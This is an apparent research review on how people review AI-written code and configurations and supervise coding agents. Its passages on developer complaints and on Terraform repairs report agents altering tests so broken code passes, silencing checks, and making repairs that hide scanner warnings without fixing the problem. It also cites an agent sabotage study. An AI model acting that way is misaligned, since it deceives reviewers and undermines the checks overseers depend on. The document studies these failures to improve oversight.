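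Two older eye-tracking experiments found that labelling code as AI-written changes where people look. In the first, reviewers shifted their gaze from the code to the tests when they believed a machine had written a patch (Bertram and colleagues, 2020, as described by Khojah and colleagues). In the second, by Tang and colleagues (2024), 28 students checked and repaired code that AI had actually written. Those who knew its origin searched more and looked back and forth more often between code and comments. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that knowing the origin also improved some aspects of their performance. This is the most encouraging result for labels, but the sample was small and the task was repair, where people have to get the code working.

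In *An Eye for Trust* (Yabesi, Amini and colleagues, 2026), 37 students reviewed patches labeled as the work of a senior or a junior developer. The students distributed their visual attention differently depending on the label, but how well they judged the patches did not differ significantly.

### Does the label change the verdict?

In the largest experiment on AI labels, *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. A sentence in the commit message, the author's short note on the change, stated whether AI had helped. This made no detectable difference to how reviewers rated the code or its author, or to how many comments they wrote. Reviewers did rate identical code higher when it appeared to come from a principal engineer rather than a beginner.

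Three of the four pieces of code contained planted faults, but Butler and colleagues did not count how many people found them. Some reviewers left no comments even on faulty code, so the researchers began requiring at least one comment. They also could not tell how many people had noticed the sentence about AI. At least some had, since 12% of the reviews with written feedback mentioned AI when reviewers were told it had helped, compared with 3% when they were told it had not. Khojah's label, a highlighted block containing a prompt, was much harder to miss.

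Familiarity with AI may also explain the result, since 97.8% of the Microsoft engineers used AI to write code themselves. Butler and colleagues cite Gai and colleagues' study at a Chinese technology company, where only reviewers who had not adopted AI themselves rated engineers who used it as less competent. If that pattern is general, labels will matter less as AI use spreads. Labels may also stop attracting attention when nearly every change has one, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). Most pull requests at He's company already have a label.

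Only one of these experiments comes close to measuring whether a label helps reviewers catch faults. Singh and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers to accept or reject a proposed code revision labeled as written by a person or by AI. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, the label had no statistically supported effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Judging a single revision is only a small part of a review, but the result suggests that the code matters more than the label.

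Reviewers themselves report a much bigger difference. *Plausible Is Not Enough*, which evidently draws on the same survey of 239 practitioners as *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, reports that 64.9% said they initially trust AI-authored pull requests less than human ones, and 61.1% said they require more evidence before approving them. If doubts remained, 43.9% would block an AI-authored change, and 19.4% would block a human-authored one. Rahman and colleagues caution that asking explicitly about both kinds may have made respondents more conscious of authorship. The AI-authored changes that respondents remembered may also have been riskier or worse, in which case their answers reflect the code itself as well as who wrote it.

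### More lines, but often simpler ones

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of what people find hard about agents' code. It reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The researchers recruited mainly through social media and a paid research platform, and discarded almost two-thirds of the 583 submissions, many because people had finished implausibly fast. The results are self-reports, and the sample may not be typical.

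Of the respondents, 55% found large or multi-file changes difficult to review, and only 2% said reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. Some changes are larger than they need to be. When asked why they interrupt an agent, 51% said it had changed more than they requested, and 41% said agents often over-engineer solutions. If AI-written changes are larger for the same task, Baum's results suggest that reviewers will find a smaller share of the faults in them.

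A larger change can still be simple line by line. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared programs by people with programs by three AI models. The AI code was generally simpler and more repetitive, but it contained more unused parts and leftover debugging code. Those models predate current agents, so the comparison may be out of date. If it still holds, each line should be fairly easy to read, because repetition helps a reader group lines into chunks. The load would come from the number of lines and from relating edits in different files. Unused code adds to that load because a reviewer has to read a method and search for its callers before learning that there are none.

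### Code that looks right

Of Wu's respondents, 51% found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 39% said agents often gave them output that was plausible but incorrect. Tidy code with sensible names doesn't give a reviewer the reason to slow down that clumsy code does. To catch wrong logic in it, the reviewer has to work out what the code does and compare that with what it should do, which takes more working memory than noticing something odd.

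Studies of the code itself give this explanation some support. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025), a review of earlier research, found that functional bugs, in which the code does the wrong thing, were one of the two kinds reported most often. Cotroneo and colleagues found more high-risk security vulnerabilities in AI code than in human code, even though the AI code was simpler. In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (2026), however, automatic checkers found more problems in human-written Python than in ChatGPT's or DeepSeek's, but fewer than in Qwen's. Tidiness therefore depends on the model, and it is weak evidence that the logic is right.

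Developers' complaints show how reviewers can miss an error. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) analyzed 1,154 online posts about low-quality AI output. The posts came from discussions found by searching for "ai slop", so they can't show how common any problem is. In one case, an agent invented external services that did not exist and then wrote stand-ins for them, so the code and its tests were consistent with each other. In another, an agent changed the tests so that broken code would pass. Reviewers who compare the parts of such a change with each other will find that they agree, and will need a fact from elsewhere to see the fault, as with the timeout.

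### Nobody to ask

A reviewer can ask a colleague why a line is there, but often doesn't need to. One of Khojah's participants said that when a person writes strangely complex code, he assumes there is "probably a reason behind it", but he finds the same code suspicious if AI wrote it. Giving a colleague the benefit of the doubt saves the reviewer the effort of working out the reason, but it also lets some faults through.

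The person who submits an agent's change may not know the reason for it. One developer quoted by Baltes et al. refused to approve code after learning that the colleague who submitted it didn't know what it did. Another described feeling like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". In Rahman's survey, 29.3% of respondents gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-authored change, compared with 14.6% for a human-authored one.

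Reviewers have to do more of the reasoning themselves when the code is AI-generated. When asked what evidence is enough to approve a change, 55.2% of Rahman's respondents chose their own reasoning through the critical cases for AI-authored changes, compared with 28.5% for human-authored ones. They also relied less on test coverage for AI-authored changes. Working through cases by hand is much like tracing a program, which strains working memory even when the program is short.

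Reviewers can learn some of what the author would have known by reading the prompt. Khojah and colleagues recommend making it available on request, so that it doesn't clutter the code. But the prompt contains only the request, not the agent's assumptions. A reviewer who read "Change the timeout to milliseconds" would know why the value is now 30,000, but not that the agent overlooked `reports.py`.

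### Unfamiliar patterns

Reviewers hold familiar code in memory in fewer chunks and recognize common mistakes out of habit. AI agents may make different mistakes from people. Posts collected by Baltes and colleagues describe agents that add a delay to hide a timing problem, switch off a type check to silence an error, or delete a method instead of fixing it. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* found problems with how classes were structured in AI-written Python that were uncommon in human code. A reviewer who has spent years catching colleagues' mistakes may not think to look for these.

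This is the least certain of the four explanations. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers need more chunks for AI-written code than for a colleague's, and repetitive code might need fewer. People can also learn new patterns. Some developers say they recognize AI-written code within minutes from its step-by-step comments and wordy style. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a 2024 study, apparently Tang's, in which 28 developers could not reliably recognize machine-generated code without help. They saw only short fragments, though, and a thousand-line pull request offers more clues.

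### The missing comparison

To measure the effect of the code alone, researchers would have to give reviewers AI-written and human-written changes with known faults, hide who wrote each change, and count the faults the reviewers found. No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. Khojah's and Tang's experiments each varied what reviewers knew but kept the kind of code the same, as this table shows.

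| | AI origin not shown | AI origin shown |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the code | Khojah's unlabeled passages | Khojah's labeled passages |
| AI wrote the code | Tang's students who were not told | Tang's students who were told |

Comparing results down a column would show the effect of the code, but the two studies used different people, tasks and measures, so their results can't be compared this way.

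The missing experiment would be difficult to design. If researchers planted the same faults in AI-written and human-written code, they would exclude whatever is distinctive about AI's own mistakes. If they used the faults that people and AI naturally make, one set might simply be easier to find. Matching the changes for length would also remove one of the main reasons to expect AI-written code to be harder to review, so researchers would probably need one comparison with matched lengths and another with natural lengths.

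### Approving what an agent does

Developers who work with agents also approve actions, such as running a command or reading a file, that may not show up in the diff. To test the new timeout, for example, an agent might ask to run a script that connects to the live payment server. The pull request would look the same whether or not the script had charged a customer. The developer has to predict an action's effects before approving it, often in the middle of other work.

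Wu and colleagues asked about seven types of agent action, and 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. People who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code were hardly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Some of these approvals may be sensible, since many commands are routine.

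Of the respondents who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported knowing of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. People may instead be watching the agent's output and stopping it when something looks wrong, as 57% said they do. Or they may have stopped reading the requests because there are so many. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, could also contribute. Only 20% kept or checked a log of what the agent had done, so most had little record to consult if they approved something by mistake.

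Most respondents (83%) said agents reduced their workload, yet 63% found at least half of ten supervision tasks very or extremely mentally demanding. Respondents most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59%). Half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. This was slightly more common among people who found it demanding to monitor agents while doing something else, or to deal with approval requests and other interruptions. The correlations are weak, at 0.24 and 0.22, and a survey can't show whether these demands led people to approve such code.

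## What does a reviewer lose by not doing the work?

A developer who writes `reports.py` by hand learns which setting it reads, because they have to look up the setting and type its name. Someone who approves an agent's edits can skip that step, and half the developers in Wu's survey said they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand. Pilots and plant operators had a similar problem decades ago, when they went from doing work by hand to watching automation do it. Researchers who study how people work with machines say these operators lose situation awareness, which roughly means knowing what is happening and what will happen next.

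### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley published the best-known model of situation awareness in 1995. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarizes the model's three levels as perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what they are likely to do next. In the timeout example, an agent changed a shared setting from seconds to milliseconds but left `reports.py` multiplying it by 1000.

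At the first level, the reviewer notices that `request_timeout` went from 30 to 30,000 and that `checkout.py` no longer multiplies it. They also need to notice that `reports.py` reads the setting, which the diff doesn't show. At the second level, they understand that `reports.py` now treats milliseconds as seconds. At the third, they foresee that this will have no effect in production until a remote server stops answering, when the program will hang for more than eight hours.

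A reviewer can fail at any level, and the right remedy depends on the level. Someone who never thinks of `reports.py` needs a list of the programs that read the setting. Someone who opens the file but has forgotten that the unit changed needs to see the unit next to the value. Someone who spots the mismatch but assumes it will cause an immediate, obvious error might learn more from a test with a server that never answers.

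In Endsley's account, beginners have to combine new information in working memory, while experienced operators can match it to a mental model, their stored understanding of how the system behaves.

Endsley was thinking of changing situations, such as flying. A diff doesn't change while someone reads it, but the system around it does, because colleagues and their agents keep merging other changes. Watching several agents at work is even more like the situations Endsley had in mind.

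### Freezing the task to ask questions

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures an operator's awareness during a simulated task. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator can't predict, blanks the displays, asks about the situation and compares the answers with what was happening. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems*, Endsley used two studies to examine whether these interruptions disturb the work and concluded that they did not.

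No one appears to have published a test like this for code reviewers. In a test using the timeout change, the screen could go blank after the reviewer has read both edited files.

| Level | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What is the new value of the setting? | 30000 |
| Comprehension | Which programs read the setting, and what unit does each one assume? | `checkout.py` assumes milliseconds and `reports.py` assumes seconds |
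| Projection | What will each program do if its remote server stops answering? | `checkout.py` will give up after 30 seconds, `reports.py` after more than eight hours |

Naming `reports.py` in the questions would reveal the fault, and even asking which programs read the setting is a hint. An experimenter could ask half the reviewers the questions before their verdict and the rest afterwards, then check whether asking early changed what people found.

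Blanking the screen also penalizes reviewers for not memorizing things they could look up. Another method, the Situation Present Assessment Method, leaves the display in place and measures how quickly people answer. It probably suits review better, because reviewers who have understood the change can answer faster than those who have to reread it.

Asking people to rate their own awareness is easier, but their answers, like ratings of load, leave out whatever they don't know to consider. Endsley's company, SA Technologies, lists her 2020 meta-analysis on how objective and subjective measures of awareness diverge.

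### Out of the loop

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested what happens when automation fails and people have to take over. Participants did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that recommends decisions. The system's help ranged across five levels, from none, through advice that participants could accept or veto, to full automation. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

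People with lower awareness took longer to decide after the failure, and awareness was lowest under full automation. Participants could still report what the display had shown, but they comprehended less of what it meant for their goals. The equivalent for a reviewer would be remembering every line of a diff without understanding what the change does.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively working out a decision to passively receiving one. Their caution is reasonable because automation changes several things at once. Endsley also lists complacency, declining vigilance and changes in the feedback people get. For example, a developer who runs the report program by hand sees how long it takes to connect, while one who delegates may see only a message that the tests passed.

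The effects of automation depend on which part of the work the machine takes over. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber gave 30 people a simulated control task and varied how four jobs were divided between person and computer: monitoring the displays, generating options, choosing between them and carrying out the choice. They report that people benefited most when the computer carried out the actions, but only while it worked normally. After a failure, people recovered less well if it had been doing this for them. Automating the choice between options lowered workload and raised situation awareness, but barely improved performance.

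Lower workload therefore does not always mean lower awareness. In that experiment, recovery suffered when people no longer carried out the actions themselves, and coding agents take over that part too. The comparison is loose, though, because carrying out an action there meant operating the controls of a simulation. Writing code also involves thinking of options and choosing between them, and an agent usually does all of it.

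Keeping the final decision may preserve some alertness. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) describes an experiment in which a computer located and identified targets and, in one condition, also released the weapon. Pilots responded faster on a separate monitoring task when they kept control of the release. This is mildly encouraging for approval steps, but the experiment measured reaction speed, and a reviewer who approves by habit is hardly making a decision.

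Endsley concludes more generally in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) that as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, its overseers become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over when needed. She calls this the automation conundrum. A team whose agents are nearly always right has little reason to open neighboring files, so when a report hangs at night and the agent can't find the cause, nobody may know where to look.

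The conundrum comes from research on fields such as aviation and driving, and no one seems to have followed developers over time to see whether they know less about their systems as agents improve. Even if they do know less, the software could still become more reliable overall. *Autonomy Degradation Workspace* describes Strauch's review of incidents, mostly in aviation, which found that the old problems of automation were as real as ever, but that safety had generally improved because people had learned to deal with problems they could not solve. An agent that makes half as many mistakes may be worth using even if each mistake takes longer to repair.

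### Is "lost awareness" an explanation?

John Flach warned in 1995 that researchers could easily reason in a circle about situation awareness. An investigator might say that a crew erred because it lost situation awareness, then cite the error as evidence of the loss. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) went further and called the concept a folk model. They argued that it replaces one label with another, is hard to prove wrong, and can be stretched to cover almost any accident.

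De Jong objected to explanations based on load for much the same reason. In the timeout example, saying "the reviewer wasn't aware of `reports.py`" also relies on hindsight. The reviewer was unaware of hundreds of other files too, and we single out this one because we know it contains the fault.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers can measure a person's situation awareness separately from performance, by checking it against the actual state of the system. A pilot may understand the situation and still choose badly, or misunderstand it and get lucky. They also argued that situation awareness leads to different remedies than workload does. In the review *Situation Awareness* (2008), Wickens noted that people had applied the concept to training, error analysis and design. This shows that practitioners find it useful, but not that it identifies causes.

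The reply succeeds where researchers have measured awareness independently, as they do with SAGAT. They have not yet done so in code review, so attributing a missed fault to poor awareness is no better supported than attributing it to overload.

### When less effort and more involvement conflict

Cognitive load theory is about how hard it is to combine the facts a reviewer has, while Endsley's model also covers whether the reviewer has the right facts and keeps them up to date. Both often give reasons to use the same tool, such as a list of every program that reads `request_timeout`.

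Designers would disagree about whether the tool should also supply the conclusion, with a note such as "all programs that use this setting now expect milliseconds". A designer who wanted only to reduce load would welcome the note, since the reviewer no longer has to compare the files. One who followed Endsley would worry that the reviewer would passively accept the note instead of making that comparison, and so would have no understanding of their own to check it against if it was wrong, as it is here.

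The second designer might instead ask the reviewer, before showing the diff, which programs a change of unit would affect. Answering takes time and adds to the load. This could count as germane effort under cognitive load theory, but the theory would still predict harm for a reviewer already near their limit.

An experiment could compare three groups of reviewers: one sees a plain diff, one sees a diff with a written conclusion, and one sees the diff only after making a prediction. Researchers would count the delocalized faults each group found, including some that the written conclusions got wrong. A week later, they would ask everyone to diagnose a failure in the same system. If load matters more, as the load account holds, accurate conclusions should help most during the review. If involvement matters more, the reviewers who made predictions should do best at the diagnosis.

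Existing observations don't separate the two accounts. Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues (*Sharp Tools*, 2025) watched 19 developers use an agent on 33 open issues in projects they had already contributed to. Participants resolved about half the issues, and did better when they worked through an issue in steps than when they handed the whole issue to the agent. Working in steps both keeps a person involved and gives them less to read at a time, so both accounts would predict this result. Participants also chose their own approach, and the agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much weaker model than those in use in 2026.

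### How many agents can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers have a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many robots one operator can keep busy:

fan-out = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long a robot can work usefully on its own. Attention time is how long the operator must then spend on it before leaving it again. Suppose a coding agent works alone for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention. While it works, the developer has time to attend to three others, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 4 + 1, or four agents.

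This assumes the developer can return to an agent and carry on at once. If it takes 2 minutes per visit to remember what the agent was doing and catch up, attention time rises to 6 minutes and the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 6 + 1, or three. A fourth agent would add no output, because the developer can still complete only one visit every 6 minutes. Each of the four agents would wait 6 minutes per round for the developer. Cummings and Mitchell later added waiting time to the estimate for uncrewed aircraft, including the time an aircraft waits because the operator hasn't noticed it needs help.

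When agents can work alone for longer, one person can supervise more of them at once (a higher fan-out) only if the time needed to check their work grows more slowly than the time they work alone. The following figures are invented.

| Minutes unattended | Minutes spent checking and directing | Minutes spent regaining awareness | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 12 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 60 | 4 | 2 | 11 |
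| 60 | 18 | 2 | 4 |

In the last row, an hour of work produces a change that takes 18 minutes to check, and most of the gain disappears.

Fan-out also doesn't measure how good the supervision is. A developer who approves everything after one minute has a fan-out of 13 with the 12-minute agent, and fan-out would be highest in a team that had stopped reading the agents' output.

In practice, people who run several agents seem to keep to a few at a time. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced users in their own research organization. Eight usually ran three sessions at once, and most of the group ran between two and four, although one had spread small, isolated issues across 20 sessions. The usual number is close to the estimate in the example, but nobody timed the sessions, so the match may be a coincidence.

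The interviews do support including time to regain awareness. One participant returned to a session and "couldn't even remember" what they had told the agent to do. Seven participants kept written logs of decisions and results, partly to find their place again. Participants also missed agents' questions and errors, and sometimes discovered much later that a session had been stuck.

### How developers oversee agents

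Developers do much of their oversight before there is any code to review. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' own company. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* describes developers setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, watching it run and reviewing the result. Someone who plans the timeout change with the agent can ask early which programs use the setting, and will know more when the diff arrives.

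These developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, which saves a lot of reading. The tests would probably pass with the timeout change unless one simulated a server that never responds.

Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own tasks for about 40 minutes, then had them diagram how they supervise the agents. The researchers compared the diagrams with Sheridan's older five-stage account of how people supervise machines such as autopilots (plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn). The researchers' version for coding agents has seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets.

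The last stage covers reusable guidance for agents, whereas in Sheridan's "learn" stage the supervisor reflects on what happened and plans better next time. Writing "all timeouts are in milliseconds" in a guidance file may help the next agent more reliably than a person's memory would, but a developer who relies on the file may no longer know the rule when reviewing code that breaks it.

Park and colleagues also applied their framework to discussions on Reddit and found that one of the main demands on developers was keeping up their understanding of the agents' work. Developers coped partly by putting more effort into planning, which keeps them involved in the work, and partly by delegating supervision to other agents, which takes them a step further from it. The study did not measure which habit leaves people better informed.

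### A dashboard for several agents

Long and colleagues built ParallelPilot, an interface to help developers run agents in parallel. It identifies which tasks depend on each other or touch the same files and proposes an order for them. It keeps a log of each session and shows all the agents on one screen, with a signal when one finishes or needs an answer.

The researchers tested ParallelPilot with 16 developers, most of them fairly new to running agents in parallel. Each worked on two small applications, one with the tool and one without, and had 20 minutes to complete six tasks in each. Half used the tool first.

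| Measure | Without ParallelPilot | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed, of 6 | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tasks completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| "Tracking every agent took mental effort" (1–7) | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (1–7) | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Clear picture of overall progress (1–7) | 3.44 | 6.06 |
| Knew what each agent was working on (1–7) | 4.00 | 5.06 |
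| Interventions redirected the agent successfully (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.13 |
| Felt in control (1–7) | 3.94 | 4.31 |

The 63% rise in tasks per minute is large, and the researchers checked that the code contained the changes participants had reported. But they did not ask anyone to review or merge code, and they did not count faults. ParallelPilot's AI model also planned the work, so some of the gain may come from better planning rather than easier monitoring.

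Awareness of the agents' status, which belongs to Endsley's first level, improved most. The gain in knowing what each agent was doing was smaller and narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither feeling in control nor redirecting agents successfully improved reliably. When asked which setup made the output easier to verify, nine participants saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose the ordinary setup. Participants rated their own awareness, so the scores can't show whether they understood the work correctly.

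Some participants' comments fit the idea that active work keeps people informed. Two said that having to reconstruct what each agent was doing in their usual setup reinforced their memory of it. With the dashboard, one described "giving up my internal representation", and another said they didn't think as hard. The dashboard made the work easier to follow by handling the bookkeeping, but it may have left people knowing less about the code. A few SAGAT-style questions about the code after each session would have tested this.

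A warning also doesn't ensure that people think about the problem. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that an agent had inserted into its work. When a monitor displayed explicit warnings, 56% still accepted the malicious code, and some said they hadn't thought much about the alerts.

### An agent that learns when to ask

An agent can also save a reviewer's attention by interrupting less often. For *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 developers who use coding agents. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting past review, and 12 about losing their own understanding of the code. Yet 11 wanted the agent to check in only at important milestones, and two only when something was risky or unexpected.

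The agent Hedwig records what a developer approves, rejects and corrects, and uses this history to decide when to ask again. It also considers factors such as the size of an edit, how much of the system the edit could affect and whether it concerns security. Developers can set firm rules, such as a ban on editing certain files.

The researchers tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks, with 11 edits in total, using made-up decision histories for two invented developers, one cautious and one permissive. An AI model judged that four of the edits called for a check-in with the cautious developer and none with the permissive one. For the cautious developer, Hedwig asked six times and covered all four edits. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, received the same preferences through written instructions, but it asked only twice and missed two of the four. For the permissive developer, Hedwig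 asked four times unnecessarily, while Claude Code never asked.

No people took part in that evaluation, so it can't show whether Hedwig's questions keep developers aware of what the agent is doing or help them find faults. A possible problem is that Hedwig treats approval as evidence of trust. In the evaluation, a history with at least 90% approvals shifted it toward fewer check-ins. If a developer approves edits because they have stopped reading them, Hedwig may ask less often, and the developer will then see even less of the work. Hedwig also records how carefully people review, which could counteract this, but only a trial with developers would show whether it does.

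## Why are configurations hard to review?

A one-line edit to a configuration file can take more working memory to review than a page of program code. Program code mostly spells out what the computer will do. A file for Terraform, a widely used infrastructure-as-code tool, describes the result someone wants, such as a database with certain properties. Terraform compares the description with what already exists and works out the steps. The same one-line diff can therefore create, change or delete something, or do nothing, depending on what already exists.

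### One line and four missing facts

In a hypothetical example, an agent adds `storage_encrypted = true` to the configuration for a company's order database on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Encrypting the data is sensible, but to judge whether the change is safe to merge, a reviewer needs at least four facts that the diff doesn't show.

| What the reviewer needs to know | Where the fact is |
|---|---|
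| The database is unencrypted now, because that is what leaving the line out means | Default values |
| AWS can't encrypt an existing database in place, so Terraform will delete it and create an empty one | The cloud provider's rules |
| Terraform won't save a copy first, because a shared file sets `skip_final_snapshot` to true | Another file |
| The database holds two years of orders | The live system |

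Together, these facts mean that a security improvement causes the company to lose its orders. The fault is delocalized, like the timeout. The reviewer could have found `reports.py` in that case by searching for the setting's name, but here even a search of the whole codebase would reveal only the third fact.

A reviewer who already knows AWS's rule may hold the first two facts as one chunk ("encrypting means replacing") and object within seconds. A good programmer who is new to AWS may not suspect that such a rule exists. Cloud providers offer hundreds of resource types, such as servers, networks and permissions, each with its own settings, so most reviewers are novices with some of them.

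Many configuration edits are harmless and easy to read. Nobody seems to have measured how the cognitive load of reviewing configurations compares with that of reviewing code, so the comparison is based on the number of facts a reviewer needs.

What a Terraform file does can depend on values set outside it. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, had seven models write Terraform files and asked Terraform to work out what each valid file would do. Terraform failed on 413 of them, 346 times because the file declared a variable without giving it a value. In a working project, that value often comes from a separate file, so a reviewer who reads only the file that uses the variable doesn't know what Terraform will build.

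People also accept configurations that don't work. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (Nekrasov, Fossati et al., 2025) checked the reference answers in IaC-Eval, a benchmark for AI-written Terraform. The benchmark's creators had supplied these files as correct solutions, but only 59% passed Terraform's planning step. Some of the rest had errors, and others relied on missing packages.

### What does a plan add?

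Before Terraform changes anything, the command `terraform plan` can list what it would create, change or delete. The list is based on the files, Terraform's record of what it has already created, and the current state of the live system. In the example, the plan would show that the database must be replaced and mark the new line as the reason. A reviewer who sees this no longer has to know the default or AWS's rule, because the plan shows part of what they would otherwise have to project, which is the third level in Endsley's model.

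The plan still wouldn't show the two years of orders, or the programs that will stop working without them. Terraform also hides most unchanged settings to keep the output short, so the reviewer may not see that there will be no copy. Some values appear only as "known after apply", because AWS chooses them when it creates the resource. AWS may later reject a step, for example because the company has reached a quota. If a colleague merges another change in the meantime, the plan may be out of date.

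A plan can also be long, so although the reviewer has less to remember, they have more to read. If forty parts of a system use the same shared file, an edit to that file can produce forty sets of changes, with one deletion somewhere among them.

Planning also requires access to everything the file depends on. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) had AI models repair files from 68 real projects. They could compare plans from before and after the repair for only 14 of the 68, which rose to 45 when they supplied some of the missing setup.

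Most importantly for review, a plan can't say whether the change is the one somebody asked for.

### Asked to encrypt a disk

A published example shows how a plausible edit can answer the wrong request. Chauhan (2026), in *IaC-Guard-V*, used Checkov, a scanner that compares configuration files with a list of security rules. Checkov warned that a template for starting new servers on AWS did not encrypt their disks. Chauhan gave the file to Claude Sonnet 4.6 to repair, and the model made this edit:

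```
- associate_public_ip_address = true
+ associate_public_ip_address = false
```

The edit leaves the disks unencrypted. The correct repair was to add a `root_block_device` block containing the line `encrypted = true`. The edit still looks like a security improvement when read alone, because the servers will no longer get public internet addresses, which makes them harder to attack.

To reject the edit, a reviewer has to do three things:

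1. Remember that the request was about disks.
2. Know that encryption belongs in a `root_block_device` block.
3. Notice that the file has no such block.

The diff highlights the line that changed but doesn't mark the missing block. The original request is in the scanner's warning or in a ticket, so a reviewer with many changes waiting has to remember it from another screen. A plan would describe the new address setting accurately but wouldn't show that anyone had wanted encryption.

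The edit could also disconnect servers that reach the internet through their public addresses, depending on how other files set up the network. The missing block does not prove that the disks will be unencrypted either, because a company can set AWS to encrypt every new disk automatically. Checkov reads only the file, so it would give its warning either way.

Chauhan's program caught this mistake by running the scanner again. It found the same warning and passed it back to the model, which added the right block on its second attempt. Chauhan suggests that a person might have accepted the first edit. That is plausible, but he did not test any reviewers.

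He tested three models on 50 Terraform files. In a single attempt, they removed the warning without causing a new one 32% to 50% of the time. With scanner feedback and up to two retries, they succeeded 68% to 92% of the time. On 20 files for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across many machines, both Claude models succeeded every time, even without feedback.

The Terraform figures for single attempts probably understate the quality of the repairs. In one version of the test, the model had to fix "the security misconfiguration" without being told which one it was, so it failed if it repaired a different but real problem. In the other version, the prompt included the rule and the resource, but a repair passed only if the warning disappeared from the entire file. The files came from Checkov's own tests and often contained several faulty resources, so a model could repair the one it was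 given and still fail.

### Repairs that only silence the warning

Chauhan counted a repair as successful if Checkov no longer gave a warning. Alsaid and colleagues also asked whether the problem itself was gone. They call a repair "deceptive" if the warning disappears but the problem remains, without claiming that the model meant to deceive anyone. For example, a policy might let a program act on every resource in the company's account. A model could rearrange the policy so that the scanner no longer detects the pattern, while the program keeps all its permissions. Automation bias would make this hard to catch, because a reviewer who takes the lack of a warning as proof that the policy is safe has no reason to read it.

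Their main test had 96 repairs by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 28 to files with a planted fault and 68 to files from real projects. The targeted warning disappeared in 83.3% of cases, but only 10.4% of the repaired files had no warnings. The researchers treat this gap as evidence that removing a warning is a poor measure of success. However, their prompt told the model to fix one problem and leave everything else alone, so the other warnings are little help in judging the quality of the repairs.

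The researchers' judgment of individual repairs is better evidence, but it covers few cases. Alsaid and colleagues could at first compare the plans for 14 real-project repairs, and they report that 10 of these (71%) were deceptive. After supplying missing setup, they could compare 31 more and found none deceptive, so the rate over all 45 is 22%. They also found no deceptive repairs among 23 files with planted faults. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both now old models, had similar results on the first 14, with nine and eight deceptive repairs respectively.

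A more serious doubt concerns nine of Gemini's ten deceptive repairs, which all involve one Checkov rule, CKV2_AWS_11. *TerraProbe* describes it as a rule against permissions that cover every resource. Palo Alto Networks, which maintains Checkov, also sells a commercial scanner that has a rule with a matching number, APPSEC2_AWS_11. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AWS VPC Flow Logs not enabled misconfiguration detected in code*, that low-severity rule checks whether a network logs its traffic. The matching numbers don't prove that the rules are the same. If they are, the models may have correctly added the logs, but with a policy for writing them that was broader than necessary. This would also explain why nine of the ten repairs set off new warnings.

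It remains unclear how often models silence a warning without fixing the problem, but the distinction is still useful for reviewers.

### Are AI-written configurations worse than people's?

A count of faults in AI-written files means little without a comparison, because people's files have faults too. *Compared to What?* (Shaw, 2026) compares files that twelve model setups wrote for 100 tasks with 634 templates that people wrote. Shaw ran three scanners on both sets and divided the number of warnings by the number of resources in each file. Small files have more warnings per resource whoever writes them, so Shaw compared files of similar size.

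| Resources in the file | Warnings per resource in AI-written files, relative to people's |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.3 times |
| 6–10 | 1.8 times |
| 11–20 | 2.3 times |
| More than 20 | 1.4 times (could be chance) |

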